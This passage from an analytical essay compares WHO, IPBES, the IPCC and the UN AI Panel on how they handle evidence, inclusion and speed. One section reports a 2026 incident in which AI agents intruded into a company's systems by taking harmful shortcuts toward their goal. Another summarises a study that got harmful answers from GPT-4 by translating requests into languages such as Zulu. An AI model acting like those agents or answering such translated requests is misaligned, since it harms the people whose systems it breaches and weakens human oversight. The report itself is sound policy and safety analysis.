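It is tempting to blame the delay on a high demand for proof. In March 2020 WHO pointed out that an analysis of some 75,000 Chinese cases had reported no airborne transmission, and it wanted stronger evidence than laboratory experiments. A false alarm would also have had a cost, because respirators were scarce and hospitals needed them. (That is a good reason to ration respirators, but it has no bearing on how the virus spreads.)

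WHO didn't demand the same proof of other routes, which weakens this explanation. In one laboratory study, published that March, the virus survived for three hours in air and up to three days on plastic and steel. WHO cited the result for surfaces when it advised people to clean them. It discounted the result for air because the researchers had produced the particles with a machine rather than a cough. WHO also assumed by default that large droplets caused most infections, though no trial had shown this.

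The choice of disciplines explains that default better. Infection-control specialists who had learned the droplet rule in training dominated the group advising WHO on protection, and few of its members understood the physics of airborne particles. But adding a few aerosol scientists might not have been enough. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention employed engineers who specialised in workplace air, and it still did not acknowledge airborne spread until October 2020. Some infectious disease researchers also had a serious argument against airborne spread, which was that COVID-19 spread much less readily than measles.

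Japan's response shows that a government could give useful advice without settling whether the COVID-19 virus was airborne. Its experts looked at where clusters of cases had occurred, and by March 2020 they were warning people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, said when she left in 2022 that she regretted not calling the virus airborne much earlier.

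### Living guidelines on treatments

WHO revised its advice on drugs much faster. In September 2020 it started a living guideline, in which a standing panel receives updated reviews of new trials and can change one recommendation without rewriting the rest. The panel used GRADE, so its formal standard of evidence was as high as any in WHO.

The first change concerned steroids such as dexamethasone, which WHO had advised doctors not to use routinely for COVID-19. A British trial called RECOVERY randomly assigned 2,104 hospital patients to dexamethasone and compared them with 4,321 who received the usual care. Among patients on ventilators, 29 per cent of those given the drug died within 28 days, against 41 per cent of those given the usual care. The drug did not help patients who did not need oxygen, and may have harmed them. WHO pooled the results with those of six other trials, then strongly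 recommended steroids for severe cases and conditionally advised against them for milder ones.

| Treatment | Trial result | WHO's new advice | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroids | RECOVERY, June 2020 | Use in severe cases, September 2020 | 11 weeks |
| Remdesivir, an antiviral | WHO's Solidarity trial, October 2020 | Do not use in hospital patients, November 2020 | 5 weeks |
| Remdesivir, for mild cases at high risk | PINETREE, December 2021 | Use, April 2022 | 17 weeks |

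The panel also withdrew advice that had gone out of date. It recommended the antibody drug sotrovimab in January 2022 but strongly advised against it that September, because laboratory tests suggested that it hardly worked against variants that had emerged since the original trial.

This was fast for WHO, but not for a pandemic. British officials told hospitals to use dexamethasone on the day RECOVERY announced its result, 11 weeks before WHO recommended it. Still, a high standard of proof caused little delay over treatments, in contrast to airborne transmission, because researchers had begun large trials in the first weeks of the pandemic and each trial answered a question that the panel had already written down. Nobody was running a comparable trial of ventilation. A living guideline is therefore most useful where someone is already producing the evidence it requires.

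### Names, confidence and a date for revision

WHO's experience suggests a few conditions for fast advice to stay credible. The easiest to meet is publishing the committee members' names. This may expose them to pressure, but secrecy did not prevent that in 2009, when reporters identified some members anyway and also abused the wrong committee.

A panel should also state how sure it is of its advice. In March 2020 WHO could have written that it had seen no good evidence of airborne spread but that few people had looked for it. That would have been accurate and much easier to revise than the denial it issued in capital letters.

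Setting a date in advance for revising advice helps because it makes a change of mind look normal. In 2009 WHO changed its description of a pandemic, and in 2021 its account of how COVID-19 spreads, by editing web pages with little announcement. Both times, people who noticed became suspicious. A fixed date also forces those who hold the old view to defend it again. The January 2020 committee had set itself a deadline of about ten days, which is partly why its wrong first answer lasted only a week. None of this guarantees trust. WHO named that committee's members, and critics still accused it of deferring to China.

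### The UN AI Panel's first thematic brief

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents were responsible for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier, according to *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity that is especially worried about AI. The UN AI Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly.

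Two months is fast compared with the Panel's annual reports, but the Emergency Committee worked in days. The Panel saved time partly on review. It issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), mentions no outside peer review. The Panel writes its own rules, so it can decide how much checking an urgent brief needs.

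The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. According to the web page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's main finding is that stopping this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It makes no recommendations, but describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar problems.

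By WHO's standards this is a fairly good start. The UN names all 40 members, and the Panel admits that it cannot estimate the risk. The Panel also promises to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones listed, which is better than silently editing a page, but it sets no date for an update. The press release was less careful than the finding. It added that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but one serious incident, even with the wider research, is weak support for so general a claim.

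Two days after the brief appeared, Bengio spoke at the UN Security Council and called for government licensing of the most advanced AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for fast incident reporting (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). Governments did not agree on a response. The United States rejected international controls, while China called for shared governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*).

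Bengio was entitled to his opinion on licensing, but Xinhua introduced him as the Panel's co-chair. A listener could easily have mistaken his proposals for the Panel's, although the Panel had deliberately made none. Later that week, Ahmed published the allegations about the Panel's donors.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief itself. They asked why the Panel had chosen this incident first, and argued that it treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model. They thought the system did what it was built to do, since an agent with a fixed goal and weakly enforced rules will take harmful shortcuts. They would rely on making companies liable, which does not require settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

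Part of this disagreement is about words. An agent that pursues its goal through harmful shortcuts is close to what many researchers mean by a misaligned one, and the Panel's press release acknowledged that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity. The Panel also answered the point about liability, saying that some losses could be too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about language. The Panel explained that words such as "cheat" did not imply a humanlike mind, but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of their group.

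They also raise a version of the aerosol scientists' complaint that the specialists who frame a question decide which explanation is the default. A computer scientist may see a problem with how companies train agents, while a lawyer or security engineer may see a company that skipped ordinary precautions. Both can be right, and the Panel could give the second view more space in the next version of the brief.

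## Whose knowledge counts: the biodiversity platform IPBES

Even with aerosol scientists added, WHO's advisers would all have been trained specialists. The biodiversity platform IPBES also asks farmers, herders, hunters and Indigenous peoples what they know. It had a political reason to do so, because developing countries feared that a panel dominated by experts from rich countries would weaken agreements on matters such as genetically modified organisms. Scientific American's *The Battle for the Soul of Biodiversity* (2018) reports that the founders thought the platform would work only if natural scientists accepted social scientists and experts in Indigenous knowledge as equals.

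### How local knowledge enters an assessment

In December 2013 the member governments adopted a conceptual framework that all assessments use. It is a diagram of how nature and people affect each other. Where cultures name the same thing differently, it includes several names, so "Mother Earth" appears beside "biodiversity and ecosystems".

The working procedure came later, in IPBES's *Approach to recognizing and working with indigenous and local knowledge* (2017). It describes such knowledge as a changing body of knowledge, practices and beliefs about how living things, including people, relate to one another and their surroundings. This knowledge is tied to a particular territory, and people often test it by using it. An assessment is supposed to work with it in four phases:

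1. Community representatives help to choose the assessment's questions.
2. The authors gather evidence from published studies, community reports, maps, and recordings of songs or ceremonies.
3. Communities review the drafts.
4. IPBES takes the findings back to them.

Each assessment has a liaison group of chapter authors who know the subject, to make sure this happens. Authors can also recruit contributing authors, who write a short passage or case study without joining the team for several years. Much of the direct contact takes place in dialogue workshops. In February 2021, participants in one workshop spent four days online reviewing a draft summary for policymakers on the values people attach to nature. After the assessment of pollinators, 52 people from 19 countries met in the Karen community of Hin Lad Nai in Thailand. Karen elders led them through the forest and fields to discuss the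 findings, according to SwedBio's *Reflecting on the IPBES pollination assessment in dialogue across knowledge systems*.

IPBES also has two self-organised networks, one for stakeholders in general and one for Indigenous peoples and local communities. They can speak at the plenary, but only governments approve the text.

The procedure has two weak points. IPBES assesses existing knowledge, so it can use an elder's observations only if someone has recorded them in a form that others can consult. Otherwise, it depends on a partner organisation to hold a local workshop. The procedure distinguishes between experts who belong to a community and outsiders who study one, but either kind can sit in a liaison group, so a group could consist largely of anthropologists.

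### From a longer walk to a line in the summary

The 2019 Global Assessment found that 72 per cent of the indicators developed by Indigenous peoples and local communities showed nature getting worse in ways that mattered to them. An indicator might be how far people walk to gather a plant, or how often hunters see a certain animal.

Researchers had recorded many of these observations while working with communities. The chapter on the state of nature compiles them from around the world and notes whether each showed improvement or decline. Governments approved the result in Paris in May 2019 as part of the summary for policymakers, where it appears in a figure beside measures such as the 82 per cent fall in wild mammal biomass.

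The 72 per cent is a share of indicators, not of land or species, and it doesn't measure how fast anything is declining. Researchers may also be more likely to visit communities that are in trouble, which would raise the figure. But the finding covers places that scientists don't regularly survey and changes that satellites can't measure, such as how long it takes to find medicinal plants. It also shows that the local knowledge in a global report is often knowledge that an academic has already written up.

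### "Ecosystem services" or "nature's contributions to people"

The full name of IPBES includes the term "ecosystem services", which covers the ways ecosystems benefit people, for example when wetlands clean water. Ecologists chose the economic language deliberately. Robert Watson, who led the Ozone Trends Panel and later chaired both the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment and IPBES, told Scientific American that they had wanted to speak to politicians in familiar terms.

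*Assessing nature's contributions to people*, a January 2018 article by Díaz, Pascual, Watson and colleagues, argued that research on ecosystem services had become too narrow. Ecologists estimated the supply of a service and economists put a price on it, while most social scientists and Indigenous peoples stayed away or became hostile. The article proposed the broader term "nature's contributions to people".

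| | Ecosystem services | Nature's contributions to people |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from nature, such as disease | Usually separate, as "disservices" | Included |
| Culture | One category among four | Part of every category |
| Local views that fit no universal list | Usually no place for them | Reported in their own terms, beside 18 general categories |
| What people do for nature | Not in the term | Not in the term |

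*Five reasons why the Science publication "Assessing nature's contributions to people"* (Braat, 2018) is an angry response to Díaz and colleagues by the editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*. Braat pointed out that more than half of the roughly 650 papers his journal had published dealt with social aspects. He complained that Díaz and colleagues had ignored this work and had no evidence that their new term would make governments more likely to act. His count is a good answer to the charge that the field neglected social science, but a weaker one on Indigenous knowledge, since he could cite only "a small but increasing number" of papers about it.

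Other critics worried about losing the attention of finance ministries. Dolf de Groot, who chaired a network of some 3,000 researchers on ecosystem services, argued that talking about nature's contributions would not keep pipelines out of nature reserves. On the other side, the Ethiopian botanist Sebsebe Demissew compared pricing a forest to asking people the price of their own limbs. The dispute had already affected the summary of the pollination report, which left out most of the report's chapter on economics but kept the headline estimate that pollinators account for crops worth $235 billion to $577 billion a year.

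Kenter (2018), in *IPBES: Don't throw out the baby whilst keeping the bathwater*, objected that the two terms mean nearly the same thing, since both describe benefits flowing from nature to people and neither accounts for the herders and woodcutters whose work keeps meadows and coppices rich in species. Kenter wanted IPBES to start from what people value, including living in and alongside nature as well as living from it.

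That June, Watson held a meeting in Bonn, where the 49 governments present, out of 129 members, supported the change. De Groot's network was not invited. The two sides have since more or less compromised. De Groot, Costanza and colleagues had argued for using both terms, and the global biodiversity agreement of December 2022 does so, referring to "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". IPBES's assessment of values, published the same year, organised them much as Kenter had suggested.

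### Who takes part

About 145 experts from 50 countries wrote the 2019 Global Assessment, with help from another 310 contributing authors. For an outside review, *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030*, Stott, Tshidada and colleagues (2025) collected 195 survey responses and spoke to more than 110 people. They called the inclusion of Indigenous and local knowledge "a major success" but found that women were still under-represented on IPBES's two leading committees, and that many people saw an imbalance between regions. They also worried that governments made too little use of the reports.

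The latest assessment, on business and biodiversity, gives a more concrete picture. Governments approved it in Manchester in February 2026. IPBES's list of experts names 61 chairs and lead authors, of whom eight worked for large companies: BP, TotalEnergies, Solvay, Tata Steel, Crédit Agricole, Lloyds, Robeco and the accountancy firm EY. Five of the eight had been nominated by their own employers. All of them served as individuals, and IPBES asks nominees to fill in a conflict-of-interest form, so its approach is closer to that of the ozone technology panel than to the tobacco treaty's. Only one lead author came from an organisation devoted to the rights of forest peoples. (Affiliations do not show how many of the authors were Indigenous.)

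It made sense to include companies in a report on how companies should measure their effects on nature, because they know what data they have and what it costs to collect. The most visible disputes, however, were between governments. According to Carbon Brief's *IPBES*, the summary reports that over $7 trillion of finance directly harmed nature in 2023. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026) recounts that some governments wanted the summary to show which sectors received the money, while others strongly opposed this. Governments also argued over whether to mention Indigenous peoples' right to give or refuse consent to projects that affect them.

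Of the summary's ten key messages, as the Bulletin lists them, one mentions Indigenous and local knowledge. It advises businesses to draw on such knowledge when they measure their impacts. The Indigenous network welcomed the recognition of knowledge holders but denounced the lack of recognition for their right to self-determination. (The African group added that the examples did not reflect African businesses.)

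Down To Earth's *When biodiversity science speaks to business* makes the deeper criticism that inviting knowledge holders to discuss how IPBES's findings should guide companies doesn't help much if they have no authority over how the findings are translated into business terms. A farmer's way of selecting seed, or the microbes under a field of millet, will never appear in a company's disclosure report. The criticism describes the procedure fairly, but scientists don't have final authority at IPBES either. Scientists do have an advantage in the final negotiation, because the summary has to agree with chapters they wrote.

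The plenary now measures progress partly by "the inclusion of information on" Indigenous knowledge or peoples in summaries. A sentence about Indigenous peoples could meet this measure even if they contributed nothing to it, so counting findings that depended on their evidence would be more useful.

### More facts or only more fairness?

Supporters and critics of IPBES's approach often agree that it makes assessments more legitimate but slower and harder to read. Velasco and colleagues write that its drawbacks include greater complexity and more difficulty reaching consensus. Members of the 2019 team concluded that assessments need extra money and time to include local knowledge properly. At the Manchester meeting, Latin American and Caribbean governments asked for shorter summaries in simpler language.

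Díaz and colleagues reply that local knowledge also adds facts. In the assessment of Europe and Central Asia, local people described how predators' attacks on livestock interact with benefits such as the removal of carcasses, an interaction that earlier national assessments had not considered. Their accounts also made the authors more confident about trends on which little had been published. In the pollination assessment, knowledge holders described traditional land rules that protect pollinators, and all the member governments then agreed to a message about strengthening such rules. People who designed the approach chose these examples, and nobody seems to have counted how many findings would have been missing without it. Still, the examples show that the benefit is not only political. The factual benefit is probably largest where scientific monitoring is poor.

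Some of the drawbacks also had little to do with local knowledge. The shepherds' observations would have been just as useful in a report on ecosystem services and disservices. The researchers disagreed mainly about the headline term and the role of economics.

The extra time is harder to avoid, because a community may need to consult its elders before it agrees to share anything. The business assessment, IPBES's first on a fast track, took a little over two years instead of the usual four, and its authors still answered more than 6,000 comments. But Stott and colleagues heard concerns about the shorter deadlines and fewer chances to review drafts. Small organisations that work in several languages would probably find such deadlines hardest to meet.

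### Who has comparable knowledge of AI

Velasco and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to look for evidence in communities and among ordinary people as well as in journals. The closest counterparts to IPBES's knowledge holders are people who see what an AI system does in places its developers don't, such as workers who label training data, nurses and call-centre staff who use the system all day, and people it makes decisions about.

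Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, shows what the last group can know. It was a simple automated system for finding people who had been overpaid benefits, and it often spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The system would assume they had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing, and could demand money back. Anyone in this position could see the mistake from their own payslips. The government abandoned the method only in late 2019, after sending false debts to hundreds of thousands of people.

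People are less reliable about things they can't observe. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. A panel should therefore give considerable weight to a benefit claimant's account of an error and less to a user's estimate of time saved.

AI users also lack the kind of shared knowledge that many Indigenous communities test and correct over generations. Most people who are refused a loan by an algorithm never meet others who were refused. Trade unions, patients' groups and legal aid offices can collect such cases and notice patterns, so they would be natural partners for a panel. Confidentiality agreements may keep data workers from taking part.

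### A definition of AI without its developers

The UN AI Panel has already had its own dispute over a headline term. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised how the preliminary report defines AI, and compared the wording with three earlier definitions:

| Definition | Objectives | Mentions that the system is designed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
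| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN AI Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The Panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio argues that this wording makes AI sound like a creature that appeared by itself, and that policies based on it will overlook the people who decide what a system is for and how to train it. He connects the wording to Bengio's concern with AI that escapes its designers' intentions, a concern that he thinks also suits companies that want their products to seem powerful.

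A definition of AI only has to settle which systems count as AI. The EU AI Act doesn't mention human-defined objectives either, yet it places extensive duties on "providers", whom it defines separately as those who develop a system or have it developed. Leaving people out of the definition can even make companies easier to hold responsible. If the law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a developer could argue that its model fell outside the law because it had picked up an objective in training that nobody chose. The OECD dropped the phrase in 2023 partly to cover such systems, so Bengio is an unlikely source of the change. Computer scientists have also described programs as learning from experience since at least the 1990s, without meaning that the programs have experiences as people do.

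Salvaggio quotes a passage in which the Panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", but he thinks the rest of the report undermines it. The omission matters more in the Panel's report than in the EU's law, because a scientific report has no later article that assigns duties, and officials may copy the definition without reading as far as page 38. The Panel could keep its definition and follow it with a sentence about the companies and people who build, train and deploy these systems.

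## Unequal influence of rich and poor countries

Developing countries wanted IPBES to listen to farmers and Indigenous peoples partly because they distrusted panels dominated by experts from rich countries. Assessment bodies usually respond to that distrust by recruiting more authors from poorer regions and reporting how many they have. But an author from Ghana might spend three years assessing papers written almost entirely in Europe and the United States and still have little say in the chapter's conclusions. Where the experts come from, whose research they assess and who shapes the conclusions are therefore separate questions to ask about a panel.

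### Where the authors come from

Most authors of the first IPCC report, in 1990, were men from North America and Western Europe (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022, *A Critical Assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Brazil, China and India together supplied 5.9 per cent of authors for that report and 12.1 per cent for the sixth assessment, when developing countries as a whole supplied a little over a third. The poorest countries gained less, and those that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income supplied only 14 per cent of authors for the sixth assessment.

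The IPCC counts 51 per cent of its 664 authors for the seventh assessment, now under way, as coming from developing countries or "economies in transition", mostly former communist states, up from 44 per cent for the sixth. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that only 42 per cent work at institutions in the global South, though this is still a record. Many researchers have moved abroad. Nine of the 29 authors with Indian citizenship work outside India, and 28 of the 59 at British institutions are citizens of other countries. An author's citizenship is a rough guide to which places they know well, and their employer's location shows where the research money is.

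Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only about 70 of the IPCC's authors, not many more than Britain has. The number of authors at American institutions fell from 74 to 55 after the Trump administration ordered federal scientists to stop working on the IPCC. That drop would slightly raise the global South's share even if the South had no more authors than before.

IPBES gives each of the five UN regions five of the 25 seats on the expert panel that selects its authors. European countries make up most of two of these regions, so the seats are not divided in proportion to population. The 2025 external review still reported complaints about regional imbalance.

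### Whose research they assess

Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, looked past the head count for one volume of the fifth assessment, on cutting emissions. They checked how often the volume cited its own authors' research, and the share from developing countries fell at each step:

| What they counted | Share from developing countries |
|---|---|
| Members of the author team | 36% (101 of 279) |
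| Citations of the team's own research | 19% at most, counting everywhere outside the EU and North America |
| Authors with more than 15 papers cited | 5% (2 of 38) |

Forty-nine per cent of the Southern authors had none of their research cited in the volume, compared with 12 per cent of the Northern authors. Researchers in poorer countries may publish less, or in languages and journals that their colleagues don't read. IPBES has a similar problem with language, because its author teams are more diverse than the literature they cite.

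IPCC authors also add to the literature they assess. At their first meeting, in July 2011, the organisers invited the teams to look for gaps in the research and publish papers to fill them before the deadline in October 2013. One author objected that the IPCC should not skew research in this way. Publishing a paper in two years is also much easier for someone with a funded laboratory and experienced co-authors. The team for the chapter on farming and forests dealt with this by writing one paper together, with nearly every member taking part. For four of the chapter's 17 authors, that paper was their only work cited in the volume.

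### Who shapes the conclusions

Hughes and Paterson also identified 44 especially prominent authors. They took the 20 who most often linked other authors in a network of jointly written papers, then added everyone with more than 15 papers cited. Thirty-nine of them were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. About two-thirds had worked on an earlier IPCC report, compared with about a quarter of all authors in that assessment.

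The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, stood out among institutions. It builds models of energy use and emissions. Of the 44 prominent authors, 34 had worked there or published with someone who had. The same was true of 53 per cent of the people who drafted the summary for policymakers, but only 36 per cent of the whole team.

A co-author network shows who was well placed to influence a report, but not whose wording survived. People who publish a lot also have co-authors in many places. Hughes and Paterson's survey provides more direct evidence, although only 62 of 275 people replied. One Southern author felt "alone" at the meetings, and another said the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves". A Northern author thought it was very hard to be heard without being from a very rich country, male or an economist.

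Where authors trained matters too. Sixteen per cent of the team had doctorates from six universities, four of them American. An earlier study by Esteve Corbera, Hughes and others found that Britain and the United States dominated the training of authors. De Pryck and Hulme's book treats the appointment of Southern authors from Northern academic networks as a way of "gaming the system". This seems harsh, since an economist from Dhaka who studies at Berkeley still knows Bangladesh. But a team with 20 nationalities may still have learned the same models and assumptions, for example about how much to value benefits to future generations.

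Governments also participate unequally when they negotiate the summary. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 member governments attend plenaries and about 40 take an active part, according to Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, a paper written to help design a panel on drug-resistant infections. Hughes counted every intervention from the floor at a plenary in Busan, South Korea, in October 2010. Ten countries made 64 per cent of them. Saudi Arabia, which spoke 33 times, was the only developing country among the ten.

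Counts of "developing countries" include both Saudi Arabia, a rich oil exporter, and the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, although the two have nearly opposite interests in a climate report. Similarly, Tandon's count for the seventh assessment includes 13 authors at Saudi institutions, only five of whom are Saudi citizens. Five authors list a Saudi petroleum research centre as an affiliation.

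### Why global assessments had limited influence in India

Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts – in the South?* found that global environmental assessments had a limited effect on Indian policy. Biermann attributed this to three factors: global environmental problems ranked low on India's national agenda, the country had too little independent research on them, and few experts from developing countries had taken part in the assessments. In the early 2000s the IPCC had eight scientists from India and 227 from the United States, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *Deep Impact shallow response*.

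A dispute about rice shows why independent research mattered. Flooded paddy fields give off methane, and around 1990 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that India's fields emitted about 38 million tonnes a year, relying heavily on measurements made outside India. Indian scientists then measured the country's own fields and estimated about 4 million tonnes, which gave Indian officials good reason to be wary of foreign estimates.

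An assessment can also put poorer countries at a disadvantage even when all its numbers are right. India emits more carbon dioxide than any country except China and the United States, but its emissions per person are about a seventh of America's. A report that ranks countries only by total emissions makes India look like a major culprit.

Biermann recommended paying more attention to developing countries' economic circumstances, involving more of their experts and building up their research. He also preferred continuing bodies such as the IPCC to one-off exercises such as the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, because continuing bodies can learn from complaints.

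His study can't show how much each cause contributed. If ministers cared little about climate change, more Indian authors might have made no difference. India has since become much more influential, and the Wuppertal Institute's *International Climate Policy in Transition* (2025) describes it as helping to shape the norms of climate negotiations. India also has more IPCC authors now, but its economic growth is probably the bigger reason for its influence.

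### Quotas, travel money and training

The IPCC's rules call for at least one author from a developing country on each chapter, and normally two or more. This has probably helped raise the number of authors from developing countries, although universities in China, India and Brazil were growing anyway. Each working group also has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, but this doesn't guarantee them equal resources. In 2010 the units that supported the co-chairs were in Switzerland, the United States and Germany, and the first two spoke most often at Busan.

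A trust fund pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel. But approval sessions overrun, and delegates whose travel the fund has paid for may have to leave before the end. They can then miss the hours in which governments settle the most difficult sentences. Governments also disagree about the timetable. Some want the seventh assessment's main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others want more time to study the drafts. Both sides argue that they are protecting developing countries' participation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

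The fund also pays to translate the summary for policymakers into all the UN's official languages. Translation makes the findings easier to use, but it doesn't help a researcher who publishes in Portuguese get cited. The IPCC's secretariat has more recently begun briefing delegates before plenaries, and some rich countries run their own training sessions. Nobody seems to have measured whether delegates who attend these briefings or training sessions speak more or win more changes to the text.

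Chapter scientists are junior researchers who check references, help with figures and keep records of review comments. During the sixth assessment, the working group on cutting emissions recruited them from developing countries through an open call. It expected these volunteers to give up to 30 per cent of their time. The other two working groups left recruitment to senior authors, who often chose someone from their own institution in a rich country. The role can lead to influence, since all the chapter scientists on the 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming contributed enough to become contributing authors. But De Pryck and Hulme's book warns that senior authors can overwork people who are in no position to refuse. IPBES offers its fellows more, with a mentor, annual training and a role equal to a lead author's.

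Paying for research addresses an earlier cause of the imbalance. The IPCC's scholarship programme supported only 90 people in its first decade or so. The Degrees Initiative funds research in developing countries on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. It reports in *14 Degrees-funded researchers will help to produce the next IPCC climate report* (2025) that 14 researchers it has funded are contributing to the seventh assessment. Some of them might have been chosen without its money, and a funder that supports only one subject also influences what researchers know about.

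Hughes and Paterson's results suggest that inviting Southern authors back would be a cheaper remedy. Several Southern authors told the researchers that they would contribute better next time because they now understood the process. The STEPS Centre's *Who writes international climate change reports?* found that 85 per cent of the 20 best-connected authors had served before. This may be partly because the IPCC invites its best authors again. The IPCC also wants newcomers in every cycle, and each returning author takes a place that someone new could have had.

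### Does balance lower scientific quality?

Critics of regional balance can argue that if half the Southern members of a team have written nothing that the report cites, the IPCC may have passed over better-qualified people to include them. Three of the 35 coordinating lead authors, who run the chapters, also had no research cited, and all three were from the South. A member of the IPCC's staff or leadership defended such choices to Adam Standring and Rolf Lidskog partly by saying that people without the best publication record would learn by taking part. That is a better reason to train someone than to put them in charge of a chapter.

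Still, citations are a poor measure of whether someone can assess evidence, partly because having already been an author brings more of them, as the joint paper on farming and forests shows. A specialist on Sahel agriculture may know which government figures are reliable without having published in an international journal. Nobody appears to have compared the number of errors in balanced and unbalanced chapters, so the claim that balance makes reports worse remains untested.

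How much an author's nationality matters probably depends on the subject. It should make little difference to an estimate of how much heat carbon dioxide traps, but it may make a large difference to a judgement about which adaptations Bangladeshi farmers can afford. In the IPCC's seventh assessment, the volume on impacts and adaptation has the highest share of authors from the global South and the volume on physical science has the lowest, which is roughly the pattern this argument supports.

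Supporters of balance reply that excellent findings are useless if governments don't believe them. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, said that many developing countries did not trust assessments their own people had taken no part in, and asked, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" An IPCC contributor told Standring and Lidskog that half a dozen white European men could write a good report on any aspect of climate change, but that the report would have a fraction of the impact.

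Biermann's findings in India support this view, though most of the other evidence is insiders' opinion. But if authors from poor countries are included mainly to make a report believable, a body can appoint enough of them and still let the same few people write the conclusions. Authors who discover this may tell their governments.

### Forty seats on the UN AI Panel

The Secretary-General chose fewer than 2% of applicants for the UN AI Panel, whereas the IPCC chose nearly 18% of nominees for its seventh assessment. The AI Panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions. Its founding resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality, so at least 20 countries must be represented, but about 150 UN member states have nobody on the panel. Its co-chairs are from Canada and the Philippines, an arrangement similar to the IPCC's pairing of co-chairs from developed and developing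 countries.

Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in the negotiations, says the bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts and also wanted the loose administrative link that richer countries opposed. Experience at the IPCC gives some support to involving governments, because those that help prepare a report learn what is in it and find it harder to dismiss. But government nominations also favour countries whose officials have time to search for candidates, and many rich countries have support staff and established networks for this. A scientist in a small, poor country may do better with an open call like the one the UN used.

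The cap on nationality prevents the two leading AI powers from dominating the membership. Shein reports from the Panel's findings that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Together, the two countries can hold at most four of the 40 seats, or 10 per cent.

Selection rules can't spread AI research across countries as evenly as they spread seats on the Panel. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The Panel assesses existing research, so a member from Senegal will mostly read about systems that American and Chinese companies built, often in papers by those companies' staff. The Panel found that most countries can't evaluate the most advanced models on their own.

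Some useful tests need much less computing power than building a model. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University in the United States translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best public model. They got a harmful answer to 79 per cent of the requests by trying several such languages, compared with under 1 per cent in English. Like the measurements in India's rice fields, the experiment exposed something that tests designed elsewhere had missed. A university in Durban could have run the same experiment, and its staff would have been better at judging the answers in Zulu.

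## Is the IPCC a good model for AI?

Despite its unequal membership, the IPCC is the model most often cited by people who want a global scientific panel on AI. In May 2023 Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues called in the journal *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel on information technology, which would cover social media and search engines as well as chatbots. They worried that companies control the evidence. Facebook's owner, for example, had sent a legal warning to New York University researchers whose browser extension collected data on targeted adverts. According to a summary by Technology Times, they thought a panel like the IPCC would have more leverage over such companies and more credibility outside the West. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023) reports their argument that negotiation between countries requires "a clearer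 picture of what is happening and why".

Five months later, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed something narrower, an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote the article with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They thought lawmakers risked regulating something they did not understand. The panel would tell lawmakers which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. It would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which Suleyman and Schmidt expected to keep it cheap and impartial.

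Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a list of design principles in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. The group, which now included Anthropic head Dario Amodei, wanted the panel to have stable funding and no regulatory powers, and to protect companies' intellectual property so that companies would share detailed information with it.

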